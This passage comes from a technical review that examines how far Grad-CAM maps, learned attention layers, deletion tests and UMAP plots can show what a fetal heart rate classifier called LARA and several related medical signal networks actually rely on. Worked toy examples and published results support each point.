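both filters have an average response of 10. The logit is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and the risk is 0.73, so the toy network finds the acceleration slightly more alarming than the dip. A deeper network can learn to tell the two apart by combining the rise with the fall that follows, but LARA had only 208 abnormal training segments to learn from. Several accelerations in a row can also look like a high baseline with decelerations between them, a pattern that can be hard to interpret even by eye.

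Lin and colleagues suggest a different explanation. The normal traces LARA graded correctly had noticeable decelerations as well as accelerations, which they say might contribute to the false alarms. If so, the network would be treating decelerations as a sign of health, which is also the opposite of their clinical meaning. Three false alarms are too few to establish either pattern. Flattening the accelerations in all 148 traces and measuring the change in the logit would show whether the accelerations caused the alarms.

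### The Grad-CAM-weighted Risk Index

One version of LARA's Risk Index uses these maps. Instead of simply averaging the ten risk scores x_i that each minute receives, it gives each score a weight c_i, the average cam value of that minute in that window:

weighted risk = Σ x_i × c_i / Σ c_i

The weighted index was higher than the simple one. Lin and colleagues suggest this means the network pays more attention to higher-risk data, which they take as an indirect sign that its attention is correct. But the difference between the two indexes was not significant, so it may be due to chance.

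Even a large difference would be weak evidence. For any set of scores and weights,

weighted risk − simple average = covariance of x and c / average of c

The risk-weighted average is higher than the simple average when windows with higher risks also tend to have higher CAM values. For example, if a minute falls in two windows with risks of 0.2 and 0.6 and CAM values of 0.3 and 0.5, the simple average is 0.40 and the risk-weighted average is 0.45.

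Windows with a higher risk tend to have higher map values largely because of how the map is computed. Before rescaling and the removal of negative values, the map adds up to the logit minus a constant, so a higher risk must mean a higher average map value. Those two steps weaken this link but don't necessarily break it. In the two four-position examples, the finished map averages 0.31 for the trace with a risk of 0.27 and 0.25 for the trace with a risk of 0.024. A network that wrongly assigned high risk to signal loss could produce the same pattern, with high map values wherever data were missing. The comparison doesn't involve any clinical signs, so it can't show that the attention is clinically correct.

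Lin and colleagues also noticed that the weighted risk jumps from one minute to the next, while the other versions change more gradually. They think the jumps may contain finer detail, but they may just come from the formula. If a minute has a cam value of zero in nine of its ten windows, its weighted risk is the score of the tenth window. The next minute may have a positive value only in a different window, and its weighted risk is then that window's score. If all ten values are zero, the weighted risk is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

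Rescaling can also cause jumps. If a minute has a map value of 0.5 before rescaling and the largest value in the window is 2, the minute gets a weight of 0.25. When the window moves forward and the peak drops out, 0.5 may become the largest value, and the weight then rises to 1 although nothing in that minute has changed. Lin and colleagues could have checked whether the jumps contain real detail by comparing them with the times of events the obstetricians marked.

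### Learned attention layers

Grad-CAM is calculated after the prediction and does not affect it, whereas the weights in learned attention layers, such as LARA's squeeze-and-excitation layers, are part of the network and directly affect the score.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Objective interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography images using attention-guided convolutional neural networks*, used such a layer to classify pictures of CTG traces. Their convolutional block attention module works in two stages. It first computes a weight for each channel, much as squeeze-and-excitation layers do. It then computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each position, based on the average and maximum across the channels at that position and its neighbours. Each response is multiplied by both weights:

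new response = position weight × channel weight × old response

These attention weights are never negative and aren't specific to a class. A position weight of 0.9 lets most of the response through, but the later layers determine whether that response raises or lowers the predicted risk. If the module gave a high weight to an acceleration and the output layer gave accelerations a negative weight, the high attention would make the trace look safer. A picture of the attention weights therefore can't show the direction of an effect, but a Grad-CAM map can if it keeps its negative values.

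*SCG with Your Phone* (Golenderov, Matushenko and colleagues, 2026) shows a Grad-CAM map and learned attention weights for the same network, which detects when the heart's aortic valve opens from chest vibrations recorded by a smartphone. In the paper's example, both line up closely with the valve openings. This is encouraging, but the network was trained on labels that marked those moments, so its output already gives their location. LARA's labels give one grade for 20 minutes and don't mark where the problem is. Golenderov and colleagues also credit the attention weights with making the network robust to noise. Their improved network overlapped better with the labels than the basic version (96.5% compared with 95.3%), but it included two other changes besides the attention layers.

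Zhou, Qiu and colleagues say that their module helps the network focus on clinically significant shapes in the trace, but they publish no attention maps and leave visual explanations to future work. Such maps would be coarse, because the module comes after the last stage of the network, where the image has shrunk to a 7 × 7 grid. If the 20-minute trace spans the full width of the image, each column covers almost three minutes, which is too long to pick out a single deceleration.

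Their main evidence for the module is a comparison with the same network without it. On 1,622 recordings from a hospital in Chengdu, adding the module raised accuracy from 92.05% to 92.66%, which amounts to ten fewer errors. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between the five rounds of testing, and the AUC stayed at 0.97. So the module made little difference to performance, and a small gain in accuracy wouldn't show what the module focused on.

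Zhou, Qiu and colleagues then tested the network on the public Czech database, counting a recording as abnormal if the cord pH was below 7.05. They report an accuracy of 95.65%. A program that labelled every recording normal would be right for 508 of the 552, or 92.0%, so the network is only 3.6 percentage points more accurate.

Accuracy understates the result, though. The accuracy and the reported F1 score of 87.26%, which fits only if it is an average over the two classes, imply the following counts.

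| | Flagged by the network | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pH below 7.05 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| pH of 7.05 or above | 20 | 488 | 508 |

The network would have found 40 of the 44 babies with a low pH, while the program that always answered "normal" would have found none. The network's reported AUC is 0.988, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for the earlier systems in the paper's comparison that report an AUC on this database.

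Such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with how the network was trained. It learned to flag every trace that clinicians had graded suspicious or abnormal, which was 37% of the Chengdu recordings. Three experts graded 390 of the 552 Czech recordings suspect or pathological. A network that flagged those 390 would raise at least 346 false alarms, so its accuracy would be at most 37%. Even if it flagged only 37% of the Czech recordings, the same share as in Chengdu, its accuracy couldn't exceed 71%.

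To reach 95.65%, the network must have flagged far fewer traces than it did in Chengdu. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues may have retrained it or changed its threshold for the Czech data, but the paper mentions neither. They conclude that the network agrees with expert readings and also performs well when judged against cord pH. It can't have matched both on these recordings, because the experts' grades and the pH values differ so widely.

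## Testing whether an attention map reflects what the network uses

An attention map is plausible if it marks the parts of a trace that a clinician would consider important, and faithful if it marks the parts that determine the network's output. A map can have one property without the other. For example, if a network relies on signal loss, a faithful map will mark the signal loss and look wrong to an obstetrician. Lin and colleagues were judging plausibility when they pointed out that LARA's maps coloured accelerations and decelerations.

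### What a check against clinical knowledge can do

Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, reviewed 46 studies and recommended a "clinical sanity test", which checks whether explanations agree with established clinical knowledge. They recommended it for SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Most of the studies used tables of clinical data, where each input has a name, such as birth weight, so a clinician can see at once if a model treats a healthy birth weight as dangerous. In a heart rate trace, each input is only a moment in time, so the clinician can check only which parts of the trace the explanation highlights.

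The toy network shows how a map can pass this check and still mislead. Its trace with a dip had a logit of 0.75. Suppose the monitor loses the signal for one sample at the bottom of the dip, and the software stores a zero:

140, 140, 140, 125, 0, 110, 125, 140

The logit rises to 6.25, which raises the risk from 0.68 to 0.998. The rescaled Grad-CAM map for the six filter positions is 0, 0.11, 1, 0.11, 0.45, 0.11, so only the flat stretch at the start has no colour. An obstetrician who saw the red deceleration and the high risk score would probably approve of both.

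Filling the gap with the true value of 110 lowers the logit by 5.5, back to 0.75. Flattening the dip but leaving the gap lowers it by only 1.25, to 5.0. The network therefore responded mainly to the missing sample, which happened to lie inside the deceleration. Many of the false alarms in Sato and colleagues' study had interrupted signals, which suggests that this can happen in practice too.

The check is more useful when a map fails it. If the map highlights something a clinician finds unimportant, either the network uses an unexpected feature or the map is unfaithful, and both are worth investigating. Selvaraju and colleagues found the gender bias in their doctor-and-nurse network this way. But a failed check doesn't prove that the network is wrong. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object that such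 comparisons assume a network uses the same features as a human expert. A network could, for example, use the most common pattern among the acidemic newborns in the Swedish data, even though none of the guidelines include that pattern.

### Randomising the weights

A faithful map has to depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image networks in four steps:

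1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Guided Backprop, which follows gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, produced nearly the same maps when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without training. Grad-CAM's maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it passed. However, on one of their similarity measures, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

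Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. When researchers randomised several layers of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its values soon bore no relation to the original ones. Someone looking only at which areas were highlighted could have missed the change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of those labels, which they could do only by memorising the training images. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although these networks had learned nothing general about digits. Grad-CAM's maps became more fragmented.

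The outcome of the randomisation test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed, with maps that highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from those of an untrained network. If an image contains only one object, a map may highlight it whether or not the network has learned anything.

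A heart rate trace with a single dip has the same problem. The toy network's filters respond only to changes, so the map highlights the dip with any positive output weights, even random ones. Traces that contain a deceleration, an acceleration and a gap would give a more informative test, which Lin and colleagues could have run on LARA with the recordings they already had. But passing would show only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map can do that and still mark the wrong places.

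### Deleting the samples a map ranks highest

A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. The researcher ranks the samples by their map values, replaces the highest-ranked few percent and records how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, the output should change far more than when the researcher replaces the same number of random samples. In the reverse test, the researcher keeps only the top samples and replaces the rest, which should change the output very little.

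*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 methods on a one-dimensional residual network, the same general type as LARA's. The network classified eight-second ECGs as normal or as containing one of two kinds of premature heartbeat. The researchers replaced each 16-sample window with its average, starting once with the highest-ranked windows and once with the lowest-ranked. The degradation score is the area between the two resulting curves. They also measured how well the map's top samples overlapped with the premature beats, and how often its highest value fell on one.

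| Method | Overlap with premature beats | Highest value on a premature beat | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 70% | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 68% | 0.885 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.190 | 36% | 0.346 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 40% | 0.237 |
| Random map | 0.109 | 19% | 0.004 |

Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the best method by a large margin, but that margin comes almost entirely from the overlap. On the degradation score, four other methods came within 0.013 of Grad-CAM. It still did much better than a random map on all three measures, which is encouraging for LARA. However, they tested only premature beats that the network had classified correctly with over 90% certainty, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms like those in which LARA's maps highlighted accelerations.

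Grad-CAM did far worse in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026). Hutchinson and colleagues trained two networks to detect dangerously slow electrical recovery of the heart from pictures of single heartbeats. One network received black line drawings, and the other received the same drawings with the area under the curve coloured according to a clinical risk chart. They then tested both on people with epilepsy.

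With the coloured pictures, Grad-CAM scored 0.999 for stability, meaning that small changes to the input hardly altered its maps. It scored 0.69 for localisation in the relevant part of the heartbeat. But its faithfulness score, based on how much the predicted risk fell when Hutchinson and colleagues disturbed the marked regions, was only 0.003, compared with 0.82 for occlusion. They attribute the low score to the coarse maps of the last layer, which are a poor fit for a thin line in a picture. High stability is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the network uses, since a map that always coloured the middle of the picture would also be perfectly stable.

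Faithfulness scores also depended on the network's predictions. For Guided Backprop, the median score was 0.70 for at-risk beats that the network flagged and −0.09 for those it missed. When a network gives a trace a low risk score, deleting part of the trace can't lower that score much further. The coloured pictures' apparent advantage in faithfulness disappeared when Hutchinson and colleagues looked only at the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly. A fair deletion test therefore has to compare traces with similar risk scores.

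These results come from 125 at-risk beats from only 17 people. A second visit gave similar results, but with largely the same participants. LARA's network processes the signal itself rather than a picture of it, so the results of Suh and colleagues are probably the better guide. But because the two studies differ, LARA's maps need their own deletion test.

### Keeping the deletions familiar to the network

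Deletions, like other edits, can produce traces unlike the training data. Turbé and colleagues avoided much of this problem by replacing random short blocks of each training signal, up to 80% of it in total, with noise. They then used the same kind of noise for the deletions, so they did not have to retrain the networks for the test.

They tested six methods, not including Grad-CAM, on three types of network. For the convolutional network trained on ECGs, DeepLiftShap had the best deletion score, 0.465, compared with 0.047 for a random ranking. KernelSHAP scored 0.025, so its ranking was no better than a random one. Shapley value sampling, which estimates each sample's average contribution across many combinations of samples, came first or tied for first in eight of the nine pairings of network and dataset, and third for the convolutional network trained on ECGs.

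Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the size of a map value reflects how much that sample contributes to the score. If a sample has 10% of the map's total, deleting it should remove about 10% of the score. None of the six methods met this standard, although most ranked the samples much better than chance. LARA's Risk Index uses Grad-CAM values as weights, so Lin and colleagues would first need to show that Grad-CAM does better on this test.

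A map that does well in a deletion test can reveal gaps in what a network has learned. Turbé and colleagues used Shapley value sampling to examine a network that detects right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction. The map highlighted a shape that cardiologists use for this diagnosis, but it also showed that the network relied almost entirely on one ECG lead. Cardiologists also use criteria from other leads, so the network had apparently learned only part of the clinical pattern.

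### Deleting frequencies instead of moments

Methods like occlusion, which delete individual moments of the signal, work poorly for lasting states such as low variability. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) address this in *Time series saliency maps* by splitting the signal into waves of different frequencies and using Integrated Gradients to score each frequency's importance.

They explain the idea with a small network much like the toy one. If the input is a pure wave with amplitude a, and the filter multiplies waves of that frequency by b, the output is

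a × b / π

A wave that swings 6 beats per minute either side of the baseline, with b = 0.5, gives an output of 0.95. Halving the swing reduces the output to 0.48. A map over time spreads the output across every cycle of the wave, while a map over frequencies assigns all of it to one frequency.

They tested the method on a network that estimates an adult's heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Deleting the 3% of frequencies ranked most important changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the 3% of moments ranked most important changed it by 10. Part of this difference comes from the signal, since a regular pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread across all moments. A deletion test over time could therefore wrongly suggest that the network doesn't depend on any particular feature of the signal.

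For a fetal trace, a frequency map could separate the rapid fluctuations of variability from slower decelerations. But the edges of gaps in the trace also contain high frequencies, so signal loss could look like variability. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen way of splitting the signal can produce maps that look clean but are misleading.

### Planting a known feature

An attention map is hard to verify because nobody knows exactly what a network trained on patient data uses. Researchers can instead create synthetic signals in which an inserted pattern alone determines the label, train a network to recognise that pattern and check whether the map marks it.

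*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) reports that most methods that worked on images failed on signals with several channels. The maps were fairly accurate when the information varied only over time or only between channels, but not when it varied across both. Maps may therefore be unreliable for networks that receive contractions as well as the heart rate.

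Turbé and colleagues point out that a network may need only part of the pattern planted in that benchmark. If a planted deceleration lasts 60 seconds but the first 20 are enough to identify it, a faithful map might mark only those 20 seconds and be scored as mostly wrong. Their own synthetic data require the network to combine at least two features and use their timing.

A version of this test for fetal heart rate traces could borrow the idea of putting two objects in one picture. Every trace would contain one deceleration and one acceleration, each either small or large. One network would learn to label the traces by the size of the deceleration, and another by the size of the acceleration. On the same trace, a faithful map should mark the deceleration for the first network and the acceleration for the second. A map that marked both events for both networks would fail the test, even though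 it would look plausible.

Synthetic signals can also test whether an attention map captures timing. In one of Rodriguez and colleagues' simulations of brain signals, fast bursts came either at a fixed point in a slower wave or at random times, with the same overall strength. In a fetal equivalent, heart rate dips would follow each contraction by 30 seconds in one class and occur at random times in the other, with the same number and depth in both. A network could succeed only by using the delay, so a map that highlighted only the dips would omit their timing relative to the contractions.

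Good results in such experiments would make it more reasonable to use a mapping method on LARA, but researchers would still need a deletion test to check whether it works there.

### Overlap with marked events

Researchers can also ask experts to mark the important events in each trace before seeing any maps, then measure how much the map's highlighted regions overlap with those marks. This still tests plausibility, but it gives a measurement rather than an impression from a few examples. The measurement is hard to interpret unless researchers also know how much overlap to expect by chance.

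Suppose a map colours 20% of a ten-minute trace, or 120 seconds, and the marked events also cover 120 seconds. If the colour fell at random, it would cover 20% of the marked time on average, or 24 seconds. The usual overlap score divides the time that is both coloured and marked by the time that is either:

24 / (120 + 120 − 24) = 0.11

This nearly matches the 0.109 that Suh and colleagues found for random maps, so the premature beats probably covered about a fifth of their recordings. If the marked events covered only 5% of the trace, the chance level would be 0.04, and even a map that coloured every event would score only 0.25, because most of its colour would fall outside the events.

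A few single-trace maps with some colour on an acceleration or deceleration are weak evidence, because the overlap could be due to chance. If the colour forms one 120-second block and the trace has one marked event of the same length, a randomly placed block touches the event 40% of the time (ignoring the ends of the trace). With several events, overlap is even more likely.

Beating a random map is also weak evidence, because a map can do so by following the shape of the signal without reflecting what the network learned. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) included a map that coloured each moment by the height of the ECG. They compared it with 13 methods, again excluding Grad-CAM, on networks for four heart conditions. The table shows how much of the colour fell in the part of the heartbeat that guidelines recommend examining.

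| Map | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34% | 38% | 32% | 32% |
| Height of the signal | 12% | 35% | 61% | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28% | 29% | 96% | 81% |
| LRP | 50% | 5% | 97% | 94% |
| LRP using only the sign of each sample | 71% | 64% | 87% | 75% |

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. Its map looks excellent for the two bundle branch blocks, where the relevant part of the heartbeat is tall. In ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the relevant part is nearly flat, and only 5% of the map's colour falls there. Using only the sign of each sample raises this to 64% for the same network and recordings, so the two maps can't both reflect what the network uses. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least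 one condition.

Gumpfer and colleagues recommend the sign-based methods but acknowledge that they tested plausibility, not faithfulness. If the ischaemia network relied on the tall spikes, the map that highlights them would be more faithful, even though it looks less plausible.

A comparable control for fetal traces would colour each moment by how far the heart rate is from its baseline. This would highlight accelerations and decelerations in both normal and abnormal traces, as LARA's two example maps do according to Lin and colleagues. LARA's maps would be evidence of learning only if they did better than this simple colouring, ideally in a deletion test.

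### From heartbeats to a fetal heart rate trace

Randomising the weights works the same way for any signal, but the other tests need changes for fetal heart rate traces. An ECG repeats the same sequence of waves with every heartbeat, so Gumpfer and colleagues could line up thousands of beats and average their maps. A fetal heart rate trace has no repeating unit. Researchers could line up decelerations by their lowest points, but decelerations differ in length and shape, so an average map would be blurrier.

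The length of the deleted windows also has to suit the signal, so testing decelerations requires windows that cover the whole event. The 16-sample windows that Suh and colleagues used last 0.06 seconds in their ECGs but would last four seconds in a fetal trace. Replacing four seconds with their average removes most of the rapid fluctuations but leaves a one-minute deceleration almost unchanged. The output of a network that relied on decelerations would then hardly change, and a faithful attention map would score poorly.

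Attention maps can be compared with expert marks of decelerations, much as they can with marks of premature beats. Such a test could start with the late decelerations that two obstetricians identified in the public Czech database for Sato and colleagues. Because clinicians often disagree about decelerations, two of them should mark each trace separately. The overlap between their marks would show how high a map could reasonably be expected to score.

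Marks can't test an attention map when low variability lasts throughout the trace, because the marked region is then the whole trace and all of the map's colour falls inside it, wherever the network responded. Scaling the variability is a better test for states like this.

### Comparing Grad-CAM with an independent measure

Researchers can also compare a map with a quantity they calculate without the network. Alkhodari, Widatalla and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning identifies cardiac coupling between mother and fetus during gestation*, did this for the coordination between the mother's and the fetus's heartbeats. Their network received one minute of maternal and fetal heartbeat times and predicted which ratio was most common: one maternal beat to two fetal beats, two to three, or three to five. It was right for 90% of the 152 test segments.

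Alkhodari and colleagues used Grad-CAM to estimate how strong the coupling was over time and compared the result with the phase coherence index. This index is 1 if the beats of one heart always fall at the same point in the other's cycle, and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. The typical difference between the two measures (the root mean square error), averaged across recordings, was 0.11 to 0.19 for the three ratios, which they describe as strong agreement.

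These results are weaker than they appear. For the one-to-two ratio, both averaged measures stayed between 0.6 and 0.8, and the error was 0.165, whereas always guessing 0.7 would have given an error of at most 0.1. The averages also hide large differences in the underlying values. For the three-to-five ratio, the mean difference was only 0.03, but the spread around it was ±0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

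The two measures changed in the same direction over pregnancy for two of the three ratios. For the three-to-five ratio, the correlation with gestational age was −0.17 for Grad-CAM and −0.43 for phase coherence. For the two-to-three ratio, neither measure had a significant trend. The network was also trained to recognise the ratio, not the strength of the coupling, so a faithful map would not necessarily match phase coherence.

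The general approach could still work for heart rate traces. Researchers could compare the map's values in each minute, before rescaling, with the depth of any deceleration in that minute. A correlation within each recording would be more informative than an average error, because a constant guess can't produce a correlation. It would show only an association, so they would also need to check that removing the decelerations with the highest map values lowers the score most.

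## Plotting the deep features with UMAP

LARA reduces each ten-minute trace to 1,024 deep features before it calculates a risk score. Comparing these features can show which traces the network represents similarly. To compare them visually, Lin and colleagues used UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to reduce the features of each test trace to two numbers, which they plotted as a point.

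### From 1,024 numbers to two

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe a calculation with two stages. The first builds a graph in which lines, called edges, join similar traces. For each trace i, UMAP finds the k traces with the most similar features, usually by straight-line distance in all 1,024 dimensions. The edge to a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

weight = exp(−(d − ρ_i) / σ_i)

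Here ρ_i is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour's weight is always 1. UMAP sets σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂(k).

With k = 4, the weights must add up to 2. If a trace has neighbours at distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5, their weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A trace with neighbours at 20, 30, 40 and 50 gets the same weights, because its σ is ten times larger. The graph therefore doesn't record how crowded each region is.

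The weight from one trace to another, a, can differ from the weight in the opposite direction, b, because each trace has its own ρ and σ. UMAP combines the two as a + b − ab, so weights of 0.54 and 0.30 become a single weight of 0.68.

The second stage arranges the points on a flat surface. For each pair, UMAP calculates a similarity v, which is near 1 if the points are close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It then moves the points in small steps to reduce the sum, over all pairs, of

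w × ln(w/v) + (1 − w) × ln((1 − w)/(1 − v))

where w is the combined weight from the graph. In practice, it pulls joined points together and pushes each point away from a random sample of the others.

A pair with w = 0.9 adds 1.76 to the sum if its points are so far apart that v is 0.1, so UMAP pulls them together. A pair without an edge (w = 0) adds 2.30 at v = 0.9, 0.11 at v = 0.1 and 0.01 at v = 0.01, so once its points are well apart, moving them much further apart barely changes the sum.

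UMAP's two main settings are the number of neighbours, k, and the minimum distance between plotted points. A small k preserves fine detail but can split the data into separate groups, while a large k shows the broad arrangement but loses detail. The minimum distance controls how tightly points can be packed, and McInnes and colleagues consider it mostly a matter of appearance. Lin and colleagues don't report either setting.

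### Which parts of the plot to trust

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much such plots distort data on gene activity in individual cells. They tested UMAP and t-SNE, a similar, older method. On average, a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot included fewer than 14 of its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings in the plot and the full data had a correlation of at most 0.4. They also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant, and by their measures this arrangement preserved distances about as well as UMAP did.

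Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that these measures missed what UMAP and t-SNE plots are good at. They found that a cell's neighbours in those plots indicated its type correctly over 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% in the elephant-shaped plot. They agreed that UMAP and t-SNE distort distances and don't preserve most of a cell's nearest neighbours. The two sets of results are compatible, because a plot can show which group a point belongs to without showing which points are closest to it or how far apart the groups are.

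The size of a cluster in a UMAP plot is unreliable too. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) simulated two clusters of 500 points, one ten times as wide as the other, and UMAP drew them at about the same size. We would expect this because UMAP's weights don't reflect how crowded the points are.

Empty space between clusters can also mislead. Lause and colleagues found that cell types were much more clearly separated in the plots than in the full data, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves mathematically that t-SNE tends to do this. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters.

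UMAP also uses random numbers, so its plots can change from run to run. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran it up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets with the default settings (15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1). In one dataset, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed between runs. Another dataset was a random cloud of points with no clusters, but its plots were nearly identical across runs and showed the same false dense and sparse patches. Because rerunning UMAP isn't enough to expose such patches, Nylund and colleagues also suggest adding a little noise to the data or leaving some of it out.

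### LARA's plot and the twelve segments

In LARA's plot, most abnormal segments are in the upper-right corner. Many normal segments are there too, with no clear boundary between the two groups, and a few abnormal segments are far away in the bottom left. The corner has no meaning because UMAP's axes don't represent anything. Lin and colleagues conclude that the deep features distinguish abnormal data well.

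They then inspected the traces for twelve of the points. Six came from the upper right (three abnormal and three normal) and six from the bottom left (three abnormal outliers and three normal segments near them). The abnormal outliers were noisy, with large fluctuations that may have come from movement of the mother or the electrodes. The false alarms had many accelerations, which the Grad-CAM maps also highlighted.

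### Why the abnormal segments cluster

LARA's logit is a weighted sum of the deep features, so training can raise it for abnormal traces and lower it for normal ones only by giving the two groups different features. Successful training therefore directly produces some separation by label.

With enough training, the separation can become extreme. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes networks trained on seven datasets beyond the point where they stopped making errors on the training data. The last-layer features of each class shrank towards the class average, and the networks in effect assigned each input to the class with the nearest average. According to *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026), the output weights also line up with these averages. LARA probably didn't reach this state, since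 some of its training windows looked alike but had opposite labels.

Test segments cluster by label only to the extent that the network classifies new traces correctly, and the AUC of 0.872 already measures that. The mixture in the corner is also expected, because LARA flagged 55 abnormal and 148 normal segments, so a region of high-risk traces should contain more normal points than abnormal ones.

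The clustering doesn't depend on which property of the trace the network learned. If abnormal recordings had more missing data, they would also cluster in one corner of the plot for a network that responded only to gaps.

Clusters are more informative when the network never received the labels, because training on labels can't have produced them. *ECG-FM* describes a network pretrained on electrocardiograms without labels. In its UMAP plot, normal rhythms form a cluster, with slow and fast heart rates at the edges of the surrounding region. This arrangement is evidence that the features encode heart rate and rhythm.

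### What the inspected traces suggest

The plot was more useful for finding possible causes of LARA's errors. The network missed only seven abnormal segments, so if the three noisy outliers are among them, they make up nearly half of its misses. The AUC doesn't show whether errors have something in common.

One possible explanation is that noise hides low variability. A trace with a true variability of 3 beats per minute can look more variable once movement adds fluctuations. Adding realistic noise to clean abnormal traces would test this explanation, because the logit should fall if it is right. Or the experts may have mistaken noise for decelerations, and the network may have been right to call the segments normal. Asking other obstetricians to grade the segments would help to show whether the experts were mistaken.

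Three traces are too few to establish either explanation. Even if only 37% of all abnormal segments were noisy, three chosen at random would all be noisy 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues don't report how common noise was among the abnormal segments that the network detected, so we can't compare the outliers with those segments. Lause and colleagues recommend such plots for forming hypotheses, as long as researchers then check the hypotheses in the full data.

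### Better uses of the same features

LARA's plot would be more informative if it coloured the points by measured properties, such as baseline, variability or the share of missing signal, instead of by grade. If the baseline changed gradually across the abnormal cluster, for example, the features would distinguish between abnormal traces in a way that the labels didn't require.

Each property needs its own plot, because features can capture one well and another poorly. In *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks*, Aquilué-Llorens, Puigseslloses and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and rebuild brain signals. The networks captured a large shift in a slow rhythm but tended to lose faster, weaker rhythms, which add little to the average squared error. LARA learned from grades, so it may not share this bias, but an orderly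 pattern for the baseline still wouldn't show that its features capture variability.

Colouring the points by patient would show whether the abnormal cluster comes mostly from a few of the 22 pregnancies. *AI-based detection and classification of anomalous aortic origin of coronary arteries* reports a similar check on heart scans, using t-SNE plots coloured by hospital and by dataset. The points didn't cluster by either, which according to the paper suggests that the network works across hospitals. However, many points that are neighbours in the original feature space end up apart in these plots, so real clustering could go unnoticed.

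Counting neighbours in all 1,024 dimensions avoids that problem. For each test segment, one could find the ten segments with the most similar features and count how many come from the same recording. The average would be about 0.4 by chance. If it were six, the features would largely identify the fetus. Segments recorded close together tend to be alike, so the test would be fairer if it excluded neighbours recorded within an hour of the test segment.

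The same search could test the hypothesis about accelerations. If LARA confuses the end of an acceleration with the start of a deceleration, the nearest abnormal neighbours of its false alarms should often contain decelerations.

Distances in the full space can still include differences that don't affect the score. For example, two traces can differ greatly in a feature whose output weight is zero and get the same risk. Multiplying each feature by its output weight before measuring distances removes such differences. Neither distances nor colours measure how well the features encode the baseline. Measuring that would require training a simple model to predict the baseline from the features.

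Any pattern should also remain when researchers change the number of neighbours, add a little noise or leave out one pregnancy at a time. If LARA's three outliers fell within the main cluster in some of these plots, their position in the original plot would need no special explanation.

An untrained copy of the network provides another comparison. *Neonatal Hypoxic-ischaemic Encephalopathy Classification from the EEG and HRV Signals* (2026) describes a simple classifier that graded newborn brain injury using features from a network with random weights. Its AUC was 0.79 with 10% of the training data and 0.88 with 70%. If abnormal heart rate traces clustered just as clearly in an untrained copy of LARA, the clustering wouldn't be evidence that LARA had learned anything.

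### Averaging the inputs that excite a filter

Researchers can also study one filter at a time by collecting the traces that activate it most strongly. Malik, Lo and Wu (2018), in *Sleep-Wake Classification via Quantifying Heart Rate Variability by Convolutional Neural Network*, did this for a network that detects whether an adult is awake or asleep. The network receives five minutes of heart rate at four samples per second and classifies the last 30 seconds. After training on 56 healthy people, it reached an AUC of 0.83 on 27 others.

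The last convolutional layer has ten filters. For each one, Malik and colleagues selected the 400 inputs, out of 20,102, that produced the strongest response at a chosen position. They took the median heart rate of these inputs at each time point, which gave one typical curve per filter. The curves showed slow changes in heart rate, but Malik and colleagues warn that this could be because averaging cancels out the detail.

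Suppose a filter responds to rapid fluctuations regardless of their exact timing. Its 400 strongest inputs might each swing 6 beats per minute above and below the baseline, but at different times. At any moment, about half of them are above the baseline and half below, so their median typically stays within about half a beat per minute of it. The median would therefore show almost none of the variability that the filter detects. If the inputs also shared a slow drift, the median would show only the drift.

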